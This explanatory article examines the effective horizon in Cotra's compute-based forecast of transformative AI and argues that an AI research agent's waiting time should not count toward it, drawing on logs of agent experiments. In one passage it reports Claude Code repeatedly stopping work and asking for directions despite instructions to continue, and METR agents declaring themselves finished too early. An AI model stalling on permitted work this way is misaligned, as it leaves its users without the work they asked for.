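# Waiting time and model computation in the effective horizon of AI research

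## What is the effective horizon in a compute-based forecast?

The effective horizon is an input to forecasts that use the amount of computation needed to train advanced AI to estimate when it will arrive. Roughly, it measures how much a model must process before feedback shows whether a change to the model helped or hurt. With a longer horizon, each piece of feedback takes more computation, and so does the whole training run. Ajeya Cotra (2020) introduced the parameter in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called the biological anchors report.

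The effective horizon is hard to define for AI systems that do machine-learning research. Suppose an agent processes only 30,000 tokens per experiment (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write), then waits 24 hours while the experiment runs on one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run. Whether the effective horizon should count the tokens or the waiting time depends on how the forecast uses it.

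### Required compute and affordable compute

In an interview with Daniel Filan about the report, Cotra defined transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution. Specifically, she means that growth would become ten times faster, so the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy, she considers a single trained model general enough that many copies of it, working everywhere, would cause that change.

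To make her forecast, she first estimates how much computation it would take to train the model with the algorithms of 2020, and then the year in which some developer could afford it. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. The numbers are large enough to need scientific notation, in which 1e31 is a 1 followed by 31 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

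To estimate when a training run becomes affordable, Cotra projects three trends, which Rohin Shah summarised for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment on her forum post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, up to a limit. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check against real data from 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. This changes the year in which a given training run becomes affordable, but not the estimate of how large the run must be, which is the only part of the forecast that depends on the effective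 horizon.

Cotra estimates the size of the training run in six ways, using the brain as a reference point. The lowest estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32 and, after adjustments, has a median of about 1e28 FLOP. The highest, about 1e41 FLOP, counts the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Another estimate takes the model's parameter count from the size of the human genome and comes to about 3e33 FLOP. The remaining three are "neural network" estimates, which share a formula and differ only in the effective horizon. Cotra gives these three a combined weight of 65%, and she reserves 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Her combined forecast puts the median year in which the training run becomes affordable at 2052, which she rounds to 2050 for transformative AI itself.

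### The formula

For the neural network estimates, Cotra writes the training cost as a product:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

P is the number of parameters, the values in a neural network that training adjusts. F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, a unit of processing explained below. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. K and α are constants that convert the parameter count into a number of data points, where one data point is one usable piece of feedback. Each data point therefore takes F × H FLOP, and the model needs K × P^α data points.

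Cotra bases F on the brain. Her central estimate is that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second, since she reasons that each synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time. She then multiplies this by ten, because human designs tend to lag behind evolution's, to get 1e16.

She derives P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass from input to output, and she expects a model working at human speed to need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes per second. That gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

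The exponent α is less certain. Shah recounts that much of the theory suggests a value of 1, meaning that data needs grow in proportion to parameters, while experiments on real networks had produced 0.37, 0.74 and 1.39, depending on the study and what the researchers measured. Cotra's median is 0.8, so a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points. Each data point takes twice as much computation to process, so total training computation rises about 3.5 times.

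Cotra assumes, without having measured it, that the computation needed for training is proportional to H, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much computation. She calls H her "biggest source of uncertainty" and considers every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, explains that H is uncertain because nobody can calculate it directly or extrapolate it from a trend, as one can with chip prices.

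### Subjective seconds

A subjective second is the amount of model processing that matches one second of human reading or thinking. In an example from Cotra that Epoch AI quotes, a person reads three to four words of non-technical text per second, so a language model completes one subjective second each time it processes three to four words, however long that takes. A model that runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP per second and reads a thousand times as fast uses as many FLOP per subjective second as a human does.

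She applies the unit to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It trained on 300 billion tokens, which she converts to about 3,000 subjective years of reading. That is about 9.5e10 seconds, so the conversion implies a little over 3 tokens per subjective second. Three to four words a second would be somewhat more tokens than that, because a token is often shorter than a word, but the difference hardly matters for a quantity that may vary by a factor of a billion. At 3 tokens per subjective second, the research agent's 30,000 tokens equal 10,000 subjective seconds, or about 2.8 subjective hours. Its experiment lasts 86,400 ordinary seconds, during which the agent may process nothing.

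### What counts as one horizon

Cotra defines the effective horizon as the amount of data it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model makes its performance better or worse. Training consists of a very long series of such changes, each of which requires evidence.

A model that learns to predict text gets feedback almost immediately, because the next word shows whether its prediction was any good. Cotra puts the horizon for learning to write "grammatical and vaguely sensical English" at close to one token. For a model that handles customer-service calls, a cautious estimate would be the length of a call, perhaps a few minutes. Her own guess is much shorter, because most of what the model must learn is ordinary English and the right reply to a customer seldom depends on how the call will end.

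Some skills in games have longer horizons. In the strategy game StarCraft, a player uses reflexes continuously and tactics several times per game, but a strategic plan plays out over the whole game, so getting evidence about strategy requires processing a whole game. At the long end of the range, Cotra imagines a model that spends a few subjective years on a novel or a proof before a human overseer judges the result, so all that processing would yield a single data point.

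Readers understandably found the definition confusing. "How much data" suggests a number of words or examples, but H is measured in seconds, which become seconds per data point in the formula. One reader guessed that the unstated step was to ask how long a human brain would need to process the same data, and considered that a leap of faith.

The units are consistent, since FLOP per subjective second (F) times subjective seconds per data point (H) times the number of data points gives FLOP. The subjective seconds cancel, so a forecaster could just as well measure H in tokens and F in FLOP per token. The reader's objection still applies to F. Cotra assumes that the model spends 1e16 FLOP on as much material as a person takes in during one second, or roughly 3e15 FLOP per token of text. If people read ten times as fast, the same brain-based F would imply a tenth as many FLOP per token. Researchers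 can measure reading speed, but how much of a robot's camera feed, or of a long log of program output, equals one second of human attention is largely a matter of judgment.

The definition refers to changes to the model, rather than the simpler "processing per sample", because the two differ when feedback is noisy. If luck decides many games, one game isn't enough to tell whether a change to the player helped, so H is several games long even though each game ends with a clear result.

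There is also disagreement over whether H belongs to a task or to a training run. Nearly all of GPT-3's training feedback concerned the next token, so its average horizon was tiny. But GPT-3 could take in passages of up to 2,048 tokens, about 11 subjective minutes of reading, and its training text contained well over 100 million stretches of that length, so it arguably also had plenty of practice at tasks with an 11-minute horizon. Cotra mostly pictures training one model for one transformative task, in which case the two readings agree. They differ when a developer first trains a model on a large amount of ordinary text and then spends a small remainder of the budget on the long task.

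In reinforcement-learning theory, which studies training by reward, "effective horizon" refers to other quantities. One is 1/(1−γ), where γ is the factor by which an agent discounts a reward for each step of delay.

### A worked example

Cotra applies the formula to a much smaller problem than transformative AI, the problem of building a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. No one had built such a model by 2020, and she asks whether cost alone could explain that.

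People need a few hours to get good at a new game, and she sets the effective horizon H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. Mice learn fairly complex behaviours, while the evidence for smaller animals is less clear, so she assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Her constants are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

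- One data point costs F × H = 1e11 × 3,600 = 3.6e14 FLOP.
- The model needs K × P^α = 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 data points, which is about 6.5e10.
- The training run therefore costs about 2.3e25 FLOP, which Cotra rounds to 2e25.

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she considers optimistic for 2020, this comes to about $200 million. A fast learner of video games isn't worth that much to anyone, so its absence was no surprise. The formula printed in her report mistakenly raises 1e11, instead of the parameter count, to the power 0.8, which would give about 4e26 FLOP and a price near $4 billion. Using the parameter count of 3e9 reproduces her stated result and matches the ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second that she uses for the larger model.

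If there were one useful signal per subjective minute instead of one per hour, and nothing else changed, the run would use about 4e23 FLOP and cost about $4 million.

### Three bands

Cotra divides the plausible horizons for a transformative model into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand. Within each band, she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely.

| Band | Effective horizon H | Median H | Median training cost | Cotra's weight |
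|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (17 minutes) | about 32 seconds | about 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds (12 days) | about 8.8 hours | about 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds (32 years) | about 1 year | about 1e38 FLOP | 15% |

Cotra's text starts the long band at 8.8 subjective hours, which can't be right. A band from there to 32 years would have a median of about 65 days and span four and a half orders of magnitude, but she gives a median of one year and says that all three bands span three orders of magnitude. A lower end of 1 million seconds fits both statements, and Shah and Epoch AI both give that figure. The 8.8 hours looks like the medium band's median, copied by mistake. Epoch AI's guide also has discrepancies. It gives medians of 1e32 for the short band and 1e37 for the long one, and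 swaps their weights. In the interview with Filan, Cotra gave the span as 1e31 to 1e38.

The median compute requirements come from probability distributions, so a calculation with single numbers only approximates them. Shah multiplied her central values and got H × 1e29 FLOP, then noticed that her distributions centre on about H × 1e30. The constants from the video-game example, with 3e14 parameters, give about H × 6e30. These differences are large by most standards, but small next to the nine orders of magnitude that H covers.

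Cotra thinks models with short horizons could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient. Her examples include customer service, routine coding and the work of a personal assistant. Her case for long horizons is based on how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, played for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few years. She argues that a model that transforms the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training algorithm shows no sign of becoming that efficient, so developers would have to train models to be efficient learners. Evolution produced that ability in animals whose generations last months or years. It might take a comparable amount of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

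Cotra also lists reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human overseers can reward behaviour that looks promising long before its results are known. Developers may be able to train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills that a model learns over horizons of minutes may carry over to horizons of days, and the agent may not have to run for the whole length of a task. OpenAI's Dota 2 system became strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Cotra expected tactics like these to need years of engineering, and found it more plausible that they would bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

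Shah doubted that even scientific research belongs far into the long band. Suppose a scientist needs a full year to produce the equivalent of one data point. At 40 hours a week, that is 2,000 hours, or about 7 million subjective seconds. This is close to the bottom of the band, and Shah thought it was a very conservative overestimate. His figure counts every working hour as thought, including any spent waiting for an experiment to finish.

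## What does an AI research agent do between launching an experiment and reading the result?

An AI research agent is a language model running inside a program, usually called a harness, that lets it read files and run commands. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, the model replies with text that often includes a command, and the harness runs any command and adds the output to the conversation. Each such exchange is a call, and the model computes nothing between calls.

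An agent has two horizons. Its token horizon is the number of tokens it processes per result, converted to subjective seconds. Its wall-clock delay is the time between launching an experiment and getting the result. The difference between them depends on how long the experiment runs and what the agent does in the meantime.

### One research cycle

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a very simple research cycle. The agent can edit one file, a script that trains a small language model. It changes the script, trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU, checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and keeps the change if it helped. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements that together cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model by 11%.

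SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for launching jobs on cloud machines, timed a typical cycle. The agent edits for about 30 seconds, training takes five minutes, and the agent spends another 30 seconds reading the result and planning the next change. That comes to about ten experiments an hour, and the agent is idle for five of every six minutes.

The research agent with 30,000 tokens and a 24-hour run goes through the same steps, and the table divides its tokens among them. The division is made up for illustration, with the model handling 100 tokens per second throughout, although real models read much faster than they write.

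| Step | Tokens | Subjective time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read notes and earlier results | 10,000 | 56 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Choose a change | 6,000 | 33 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Write the code | 8,000 | 44 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Launch the run | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 24 hours |
| Read the logs and judge the result | 5,000 | 28 minutes | 50 seconds |
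| Total | 30,000 | 2.8 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes |

Measuring by the calendar instead of by tokens therefore makes the horizon 8.6 times as long.

### When the calendar gives the shorter horizon

If the run took five minutes instead of 24 hours and the agent did everything else as before, it would still process 30,000 tokens, so the token horizon would still be 10,000 subjective seconds. But the delay would fall to 300 seconds, about 3% of the token horizon. With 30,000 tokens per experiment, the two measures are equal when the run takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

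A model generating 100 tokens per second gets through about 33 subjective seconds in each ordinary second, so it only has to work 3% of the time for its subjective time to match elapsed time. The agent with the 24-hour run works for five minutes a day, or 0.35% of the time, so its subjective time falls far behind. The autoresearch agent works for one minute in six, generating 6,000 tokens, or 33 subjective minutes, for each five-minute run.

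Many of the public tests of research agents involve short runs like this. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human, but their teams didn't disclose how much computation the agents used, so outsiders can't calculate their token horizons. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a similar contest that limited training to ten minutes on eight H100s. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and many participants used coding agents.

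These contests are probably a poor guide to how long experiments take in general, because contests need results that take little computation to check, which favors short runs. In its July analysis of the speedrun, METR (2026) pointed out that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computation before it can tell whether a change to a frontier model's pretraining works.

### How long agents wait in practice

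Comparing the two horizons for a real system requires a log that separates waiting from generation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) published an unusually detailed one in *Athanor*. They asked four agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 5.5 with its own eight-GPU machine, to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model trained only to predict text. The agents had 104 hours and no research advice. They raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, about the same as the 66.5 scored by the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

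The campaign took about 416 agent hours. For 87% of that time, an agent was waiting for jobs to finish and processing no tokens. Agents were working for about 9% of the time. Only 3.6% of the total, or 15 hours, went on reasoning, and most of the remaining working time went on running commands. The median turn lasted four seconds. A typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes, so feedback arrived about two hours after launch. Each agent's first full fine-tuning run took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours.

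Other measurements are coarser but point the same way:

- Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VibeTraining-Bench*, gave six agents eight GPUs each and between 16 and 24 hours per task to improve a small model. Waiting, together with submitting models and having them graded, took 76–91% of the elapsed time on a mathematics task. On a task about operating a computer terminal, the share ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on the agent.
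- *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project of about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of the time was training or queueing for a GPU, and the median substantive run took about 2.5 hours. The agent used tens of millions of tokens, but this is an estimate from the budget.
- *IdleSpec* (2026) measured agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Running code and other tools took more than 12.5 times as long as the model's reasoning, and a small number of long waits made up most of the idle time.

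Queueing is worth separating from training, although the ten-week project didn't. If the example's agent queues for six hours before its 24-hour run, the delay grows by a quarter, but neither the agent nor the experiment uses more computation.

None of the earlier benchmarks was designed to measure waiting. MLE-bench gave agents 24 hours per competition, and PaperBench gave them 12 hours to replicate published papers. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research tasks, gave agents and 61 human experts up to eight hours under equivalent conditions. In all three, an hour spent waiting for a training run counts toward the limit just as an hour of thinking does, so an agent that organises its waiting badly gets a lower score and looks like a worse researcher.

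Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic's internal evaluation has agents optimise a model on a machine without GPUs, while OpenAI's uses the NanoGPT speedrun on one H100 for less than a day. The experiments that agents run in the companies' everyday research may take much longer than these tests.

### Stopping

The simplest thing an agent can do after launching an experiment is end its turn. Zhou and colleagues designed their system around this. The command that launches a job returns immediately, and the job runs in the background. When the job finishes, the system adds the result to the agent's conversation, which starts the next call.

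An agent that stops working may stay idle until something prompts it to continue. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research, describes having two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, work on a version of the speedrun for two weeks. Claude Code kept deciding that it had run out of promising ideas and asking for directions, although its instructions told it to carry on. It lost about 22 hours this way in its first session, including a stretch of two and a half hours that ended when someone typed "let's keep the loop running". Codex had almost no such idle time. METR had a similar problem with agents that declared themselves finished too early, so its harness prompted them to continue until they had used a large number of tokens.

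Claude Code was not waiting for an experiment during those hours. Estimating an agent's wall-clock delay by dividing a project's length by its number of experiments counts such gaps as part of the delay.

### Checking the logs early

An agent can also poll a run, which means checking on it while it is in progress. Suppose the example's agent reads the log every ten minutes for 24 hours and processes 200 new tokens each time. The 144 checks add 28,800 tokens, nearly doubling the agent's token horizon. Hourly checks would add only 4,800.

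In return, the agent may learn the result sooner. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training) was worth adopting, under a rule about speed and accuracy. Within half an hour of training, it was clear that eight of the nine couldn't pass. A careful engineer would have stopped those eight and finished in 4.0 hours. Opus trained all nine to the end, using 50 runs, and took 19.0 hours to reach the same correct answer. So the length of a run is only an upper limit on the delay before useful feedback. If the example's agent can see after two hours that training has failed, its delay is two hours, even if the run was planned to take a day.

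But early evidence can mislead. Prime Intellect found that Codex sometimes stopped runs before the end of the training schedule, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) falls and accuracy usually improves. In its later experiments with 18 models, the weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one failed run, or treated a crash caused by their own code as evidence against the idea.

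One finished run may not be enough to judge a result, since two runs of the same script give slightly different results. METR told its agents to test ideas with a few runs and then confirm the promising ones with eight. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs passed the target. In the project by Zhou and colleagues, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as expected when a search picks out lucky scores. The effective horizon may then span several runs, as it may span several games when luck often decides who wins.

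Repeating a run affects the two measures differently. If the agent in the example needs three runs, the delay is still 24 hours with three GPUs but 72 hours with one. In both cases the agent reads three logs instead of one, which adds about 10,000 tokens under the division of tokens above.

### Running other experiments

An agent can start more experiments while it waits. With eight GPUs, the example's agent could launch eight runs a day. Each result would still arrive 24 hours after launch, but the agent would get one every three hours on average. It would process 240,000 tokens a day, or about 22 subjective hours, so its subjective time would pass almost as fast as calendar time.

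SkyPilot ran autoresearch with Claude Code on 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which roughly 700 gave valid results, at a rate of 90 an hour compared with ten on one GPU. It ran 10 to 13 experiments at once and could test six model widths in a single five-minute wave, whereas an agent with one GPU tries one change and looks at the result before trying another. The tokens cost about $9, or one cent per experiment, and the whole session cost just under $300. SkyPilot has a commercial interest in running jobs this way, and its claim that the agent reached the same result nine times faster relies on a simulated one-GPU run, but the experiment rates follow from simple arithmetic.

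METR gave agents 32 GPUs and tools for running experiments in the background, with a budget of up to $10,000 and five days per agent. It estimated that these agents waited less and spent their token budget about twice as fast as agents in its earlier eight-GPU setup, although it describes this as anecdotal. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. The best two models improved on the existing record by about 1.5% and 1%.

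Agents often use parallel hardware badly. Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight models on simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs and their results at the original speed. Only 52% of the GPU time went to work that the answer required, while 22% went to unnecessary runs and 26% was idle. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy didn't fix this, and it increased the share of unnecessary work from 21% to 26%. A harness removed over 80% of the extra time by having the agent write a plan, running the plan automatically, and calling the agent back only when a result needed judgment.

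Pakhomov and colleagues also mention that MLE-bench's developers, in the logs they inspected, found no attempt to use an extra GPU, and that agents on RE-Bench seldom ran jobs in the background, even when reminded. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar problem in a 2026 test on a hard AI research task, where the agent got less done because it spent a lot of time waiting for many runs. Its author thought better prompting could easily fix some of this.

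*IdleSpec* proposes that an agent with no spare GPU plan its next steps while it waits for the result. The wait would be just as long, but the agent would use more tokens, possibly many more, since a model generating 100 tokens per second could produce 8.6 million during a 24-hour run. Some of that planning would be wasted whenever the result differed from what the agent expected.

### What it costs to hold the context

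The token counts so far include only text that the agent reads or writes for the first time. But a language model has no memory between calls, so each call has to include the whole conversation, with all its instructions, code and logs, as the model's context. Providers usually store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed so they can be reused, which is called prompt caching. Each call then needs new computation mainly for the new tokens, though the model still has to read the stored results.

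Keeping a cache during a wait takes up storage but requires no FLOP. However, providers delete unused caches, often within an hour. If the cache is gone after a 24-hour run, the next call has to process the entire context again. For a context of 200,000 tokens, this would add about 67,000 subjective seconds, or 18.5 hours, nearly seven times as much as everything else the agent does in the cycle. Waiting can therefore increase the token horizon even for an agent that does nothing while it waits.

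Agents can avoid most of this cost by keeping notes. Prime Intellect's agents kept a log file so that a new session could take over from an old one, and Zhou and colleagues store every request, result and note outside the conversation. The agent in the running example similarly begins each cycle by reading 10,000 tokens of notes and earlier results.

Most of the tokens that real agents process are re-read from earlier calls. The four agents in the project by Zhou and colleagues made 8,243 calls, which read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache, or about 546,000 per call, and wrote only 29.8 million to it. All of the agents' processing cost $1,074, so the cached tokens cost at most 24 cents per million. Prime Intellect's two agents used 23.9 billion tokens for about 10,000 runs, or 2.4 million per run, but that figure includes cached tokens, so it is a poor measure of how much new text they processed.

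Prime Intellect experimented with 18 models, and its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives a breakdown by model. In the most successful attempt, Claude Fable 5 appears to have run 811 experiments in 8.7 days, with about 800 million input tokens and 1.1 million output tokens. The table compares this attempt with the campaign by Zhou and colleagues, using the 500 jobs their agents launched. The token and time columns are averages per experiment.

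| | Calendar time | Tokens without re-reading | Tokens with re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 24 hours | 30,000 (2.8 subjective hours) | depends on the context |
| Zhou and colleagues | 50 minutes | about 60,000 (5.5 subjective hours) | about 9 million (35 subjective days) |
| Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 | 15 minutes | about 1,400, output only (8 subjective minutes) | about 1 million (4 subjective days) |

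The agents in the campaign by Zhou and colleagues spent 87% of their time waiting, yet their token horizon is longer than their average calendar time per experiment, which was 50 minutes. It is also longer than the two-hour delay of a typical reinforcement-learning job and its evaluation. Counting only the 255 full evaluations they requested as feedback roughly doubles the token horizon, to about 11 subjective hours.

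The tokens Claude Fable 5 wrote come to about 8 subjective minutes per experiment, half of the calendar time. This count leaves out the code and logs it read for the first time. Adding its re-reading gives 4 subjective days.

Counting every cached token would also move the horizon for Zhou and colleagues from Cotra's medium band into her long one, but it would overstate the computation, because the model skips most of the work for cached text. The 60,000 tokens are a better measure. They may include some old text that the agents had to process again after the cache expired, but processing it again takes as much computation as it did the first time.

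## Why does the forecast count the model's computation and not the waiting?

It made sense to leave cached tokens out of the horizon because a model does little computation on them. The same reasoning applies to waiting, since the model does no computation while an agent waits for an experiment.

### What the formula multiplies

Each data point takes F × H FLOP. At Cotra's central value for F, 1e16, the research agent's 10,000 subjective seconds per experiment require 1e20 FLOP. If a forecaster used the experiment's 86,400 seconds instead, the estimate would be 8.6e20 FLOP. The difference is the computation for about 229,000 tokens of reading and thinking that the agent never does.

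The error from counting waiting time grows with the wait. If the run took 30 days and the agent still processed 30,000 tokens, the data point would require 1e20 FLOP, but counting calendar time would give 2.6e22 FLOP.

Cotra distinguishes subjective time from clock time. She notes in a footnote that researchers can choose how many passes per second a model runs, so its speed isn't fixed the way its parameter count is. She expects that training over long horizons would need thousands of passes per second, because it would take too long at human speed. In her example, a model spends a few subjective years on a theorem, which might take a few hours on the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, so the model would be running nearly 9,000 times as fast as a person thinks. At that speed, people could interact with it for only a tiny part of its training.

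The speed-up doesn't change the FLOP per data point, so Cotra still counts the theorem attempt as years. By the same logic, 2.8 subjective hours of processing spread over a day should count as 2.8 hours.

The formula also has no term for how long training lasts, and Astral Codex Ten notes that her forecast left this out. Waiting can therefore delay a training run without adding to its estimated computation.

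### An agent that acts only at the start

Cotra makes a version of this argument in her list of reasons why horizons may be shorter than they look. In some tasks, the agent only has to act briefly at the beginning of the episode, but the consequences take a long time to play out before the trainers can work out the reward. Because the model runs for only a fraction of the episode, the effective horizon is correspondingly shorter.

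The research agent mostly fits this description. It processes 25,000 tokens before the run and another 5,000 afterwards to read the logs. If the trainers took the reward directly from the experiment's score, the agent wouldn't need to read the logs, and the horizon would fall from 10,000 subjective seconds to about 8,300.

The gap can be much wider than in this example. Elsewhere in the list, Cotra describes a venture capitalist's work as a series of roughly independent episodes of learning about a company and deciding whether to invest. Suppose a model spends 40 subjective hours on each company and the investment takes ten years to pay off. The horizon would be about 315 million seconds if the wait counted, well inside Cotra's long band. With only the model's processing counted, it would be 144,000 subjective seconds, which is in the medium band. Nobody would train a model this way, but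 the obstacle would be the ten-year wait for each signal, not the cost of compute.

Cotra's argument assumes that running the environment takes substantially less computation than running the agent. She needs this premise because F × H covers only the model's own processing, so a forecaster can ignore the environment's computation only if it is small. For the investor it is zero, because the company spends its ten years in the world and not on a computer. In machine learning the premise often fails, because the environment is itself a training run. The estimate then omits the experiment's FLOP, which depend on the hardware and how heavily it is used. Multiplying F by the hours the agent waited would not correctly account for them.

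### Why calendar time seems natural

Forecasters understandably start from calendar time, because H is in seconds and the easiest way to guess it is to ask how long a person takes to do the job. Cotra does this too, with examples ranging from phone calls to animal generations. Someone who does the same for AI research will think of "months of research" and conclude that the horizon is months long. Shah's example of a scientist who works 2,000 hours for one data point is a more careful version of the same idea.

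Elapsed time is quite a good measure of computation for people and animals, because a brain keeps running while its owner waits. Cotra's estimate from a human lifetime includes every second the person spent asleep or standing in a queue. A phone call or a video game also keeps a person busy more or less throughout. But a language model uses no computation between calls, so the length of its job may be a very poor measure of how much it processed.

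Suppose the research agent works on a three-month project, running one experiment a day, and a supervisor judges only the project as a whole. Its 90 experiments take 2.7 million tokens, or 900,000 subjective seconds, which is a little over ten days. Counting calendar time instead would give 7.8 million seconds and move the project from Cotra's medium band to her long one. Counting only a person's working hours doesn't fix the problem, since 13 weeks of 40 hours is still 1.9 million seconds. If the supervisor judged each experiment separately, H would drop back to 10,000 subjective seconds, although the project would take just as long.

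The length of the human job gives the right horizon when the agent works throughout. If a problem would take a person 24 hours of uninterrupted thought, a model that does the same amount of thinking processes about 259,000 tokens. Its horizon is 24 subjective hours, even though it would finish in 43 minutes at 100 tokens per second.

| Case | Elapsed time | Tokens processed | Effective horizon H |
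|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent, 24-hour run | 24 hours | 30,000 | 2.8 subjective hours |
| Research agent, 30-day run | 30 days | 30,000 | 2.8 subjective hours |
| A person's 24 hours of thought, done by a model at 100 tokens per second | 43 minutes | 259,000 | 24 subjective hours |
| A model working nonstop for a day at 100 tokens per second | 24 hours | 8.6 million | 33 subjective days |

The first and last rows have the same elapsed time, but their horizons differ by a factor of almost 300.

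A stronger argument for calendar time is that some feedback takes a long time to arrive, and running the model faster doesn't help. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to test them in real conditions and wait for failures they can learn from, and people may not want to use a system that still has bugs. This seems right, and it's a reason to expect some training to be slow. But the waiting doesn't increase the FLOP needed for each data point, which is all H is meant to account for.

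### Does a horizon belong to the task or to the training?

Two commenters argued at length, in a forum discussion of Cotra's report, over whether H belongs to a task or to a training run.

One of them took the task view. The other read Cotra's definition as the number of subjective seconds per sample during training. He or she also suggested that humans have a horizon of about a second, since our brains are constantly updating, and that a model might not need a longer one. The first replied that this confuses the task with the algorithm that learns it. A person's brain may well update every second while the person does a job whose results take a year to appear.

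The argument for the task view was practical. A model that summarises text as well as a human should arrive earlier than a human-level personal assistant, even if developers pretrain both on the same text. H is the only parameter in the formula that can plausibly reflect this difference, because researchers measured the scaling laws behind the other constants on easy tasks. Anyone who defines H by the training method needs another way to account for the task's difficulty.

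The two ended up closer than they began. The defender of the task view conceded that Cotra's definition does seem to fit the other reading, and both agreed that the average horizon would be short if fine-tuning on the long task took very little computation. The defender still gave the short, medium and long bands weights of 30%, 40% and 10%, while the other commenter gave them 50%, 20% and 10%. When the defender put all the weight on short horizons, the median forecast moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. The other commenter did the same and got 2031, but had also changed some other parameters.

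Although tasks have durations, the commenter who defended the task view measured GPT-3's longest possible horizon by how many tokens it could take in at once, rather than by calendar time. Both commenters counted what the model processes but disagreed about which processing to include.

Cotra considers the same problem in her report, where she asks how skills learned over different timescales average out into one horizon. She describes three possibilities and is very uncertain which is right:

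- Next-word prediction and similar training accounts for nearly all of the cost, and the model then needs very little practice on long tasks. H is then short.
- Some fixed share of the data, such as 1% or 10%, has to come from long tasks. H is then at least that share of the long horizon.
- Skills carry over partially from each timescale to the next. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next one, and so on, up to about 32 subjective years.

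In the last case, the answer depends heavily on q. H is about 15 subjective minutes if q is 0.8 and about 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2. Cotra leaned toward the view that long tasks dominate when she began her research, but became less sure as she went on.

For the research agent, suppose that 1% of the data points are full research cycles and the rest take one subjective second each. The average horizon is then about 101 subjective seconds. If a forecaster counted the 24-hour wait instead, the average would be about 865 seconds. Averaging makes both numbers much smaller, but the calendar figure is still more than eight times too large.

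### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra published an update to her forecast. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) noted the change in her median, and a reader of that post pointed out that she also gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Several of her reasons involved horizons, and AI research in particular.

In 2020, Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would probably be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because AI developers could then build the AI scientist. If human developers would need about ten years to build one, and AI developers made the field ten times as fast, it would take about one year. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so she lowered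 her estimates of both the model's size and its effective horizon.

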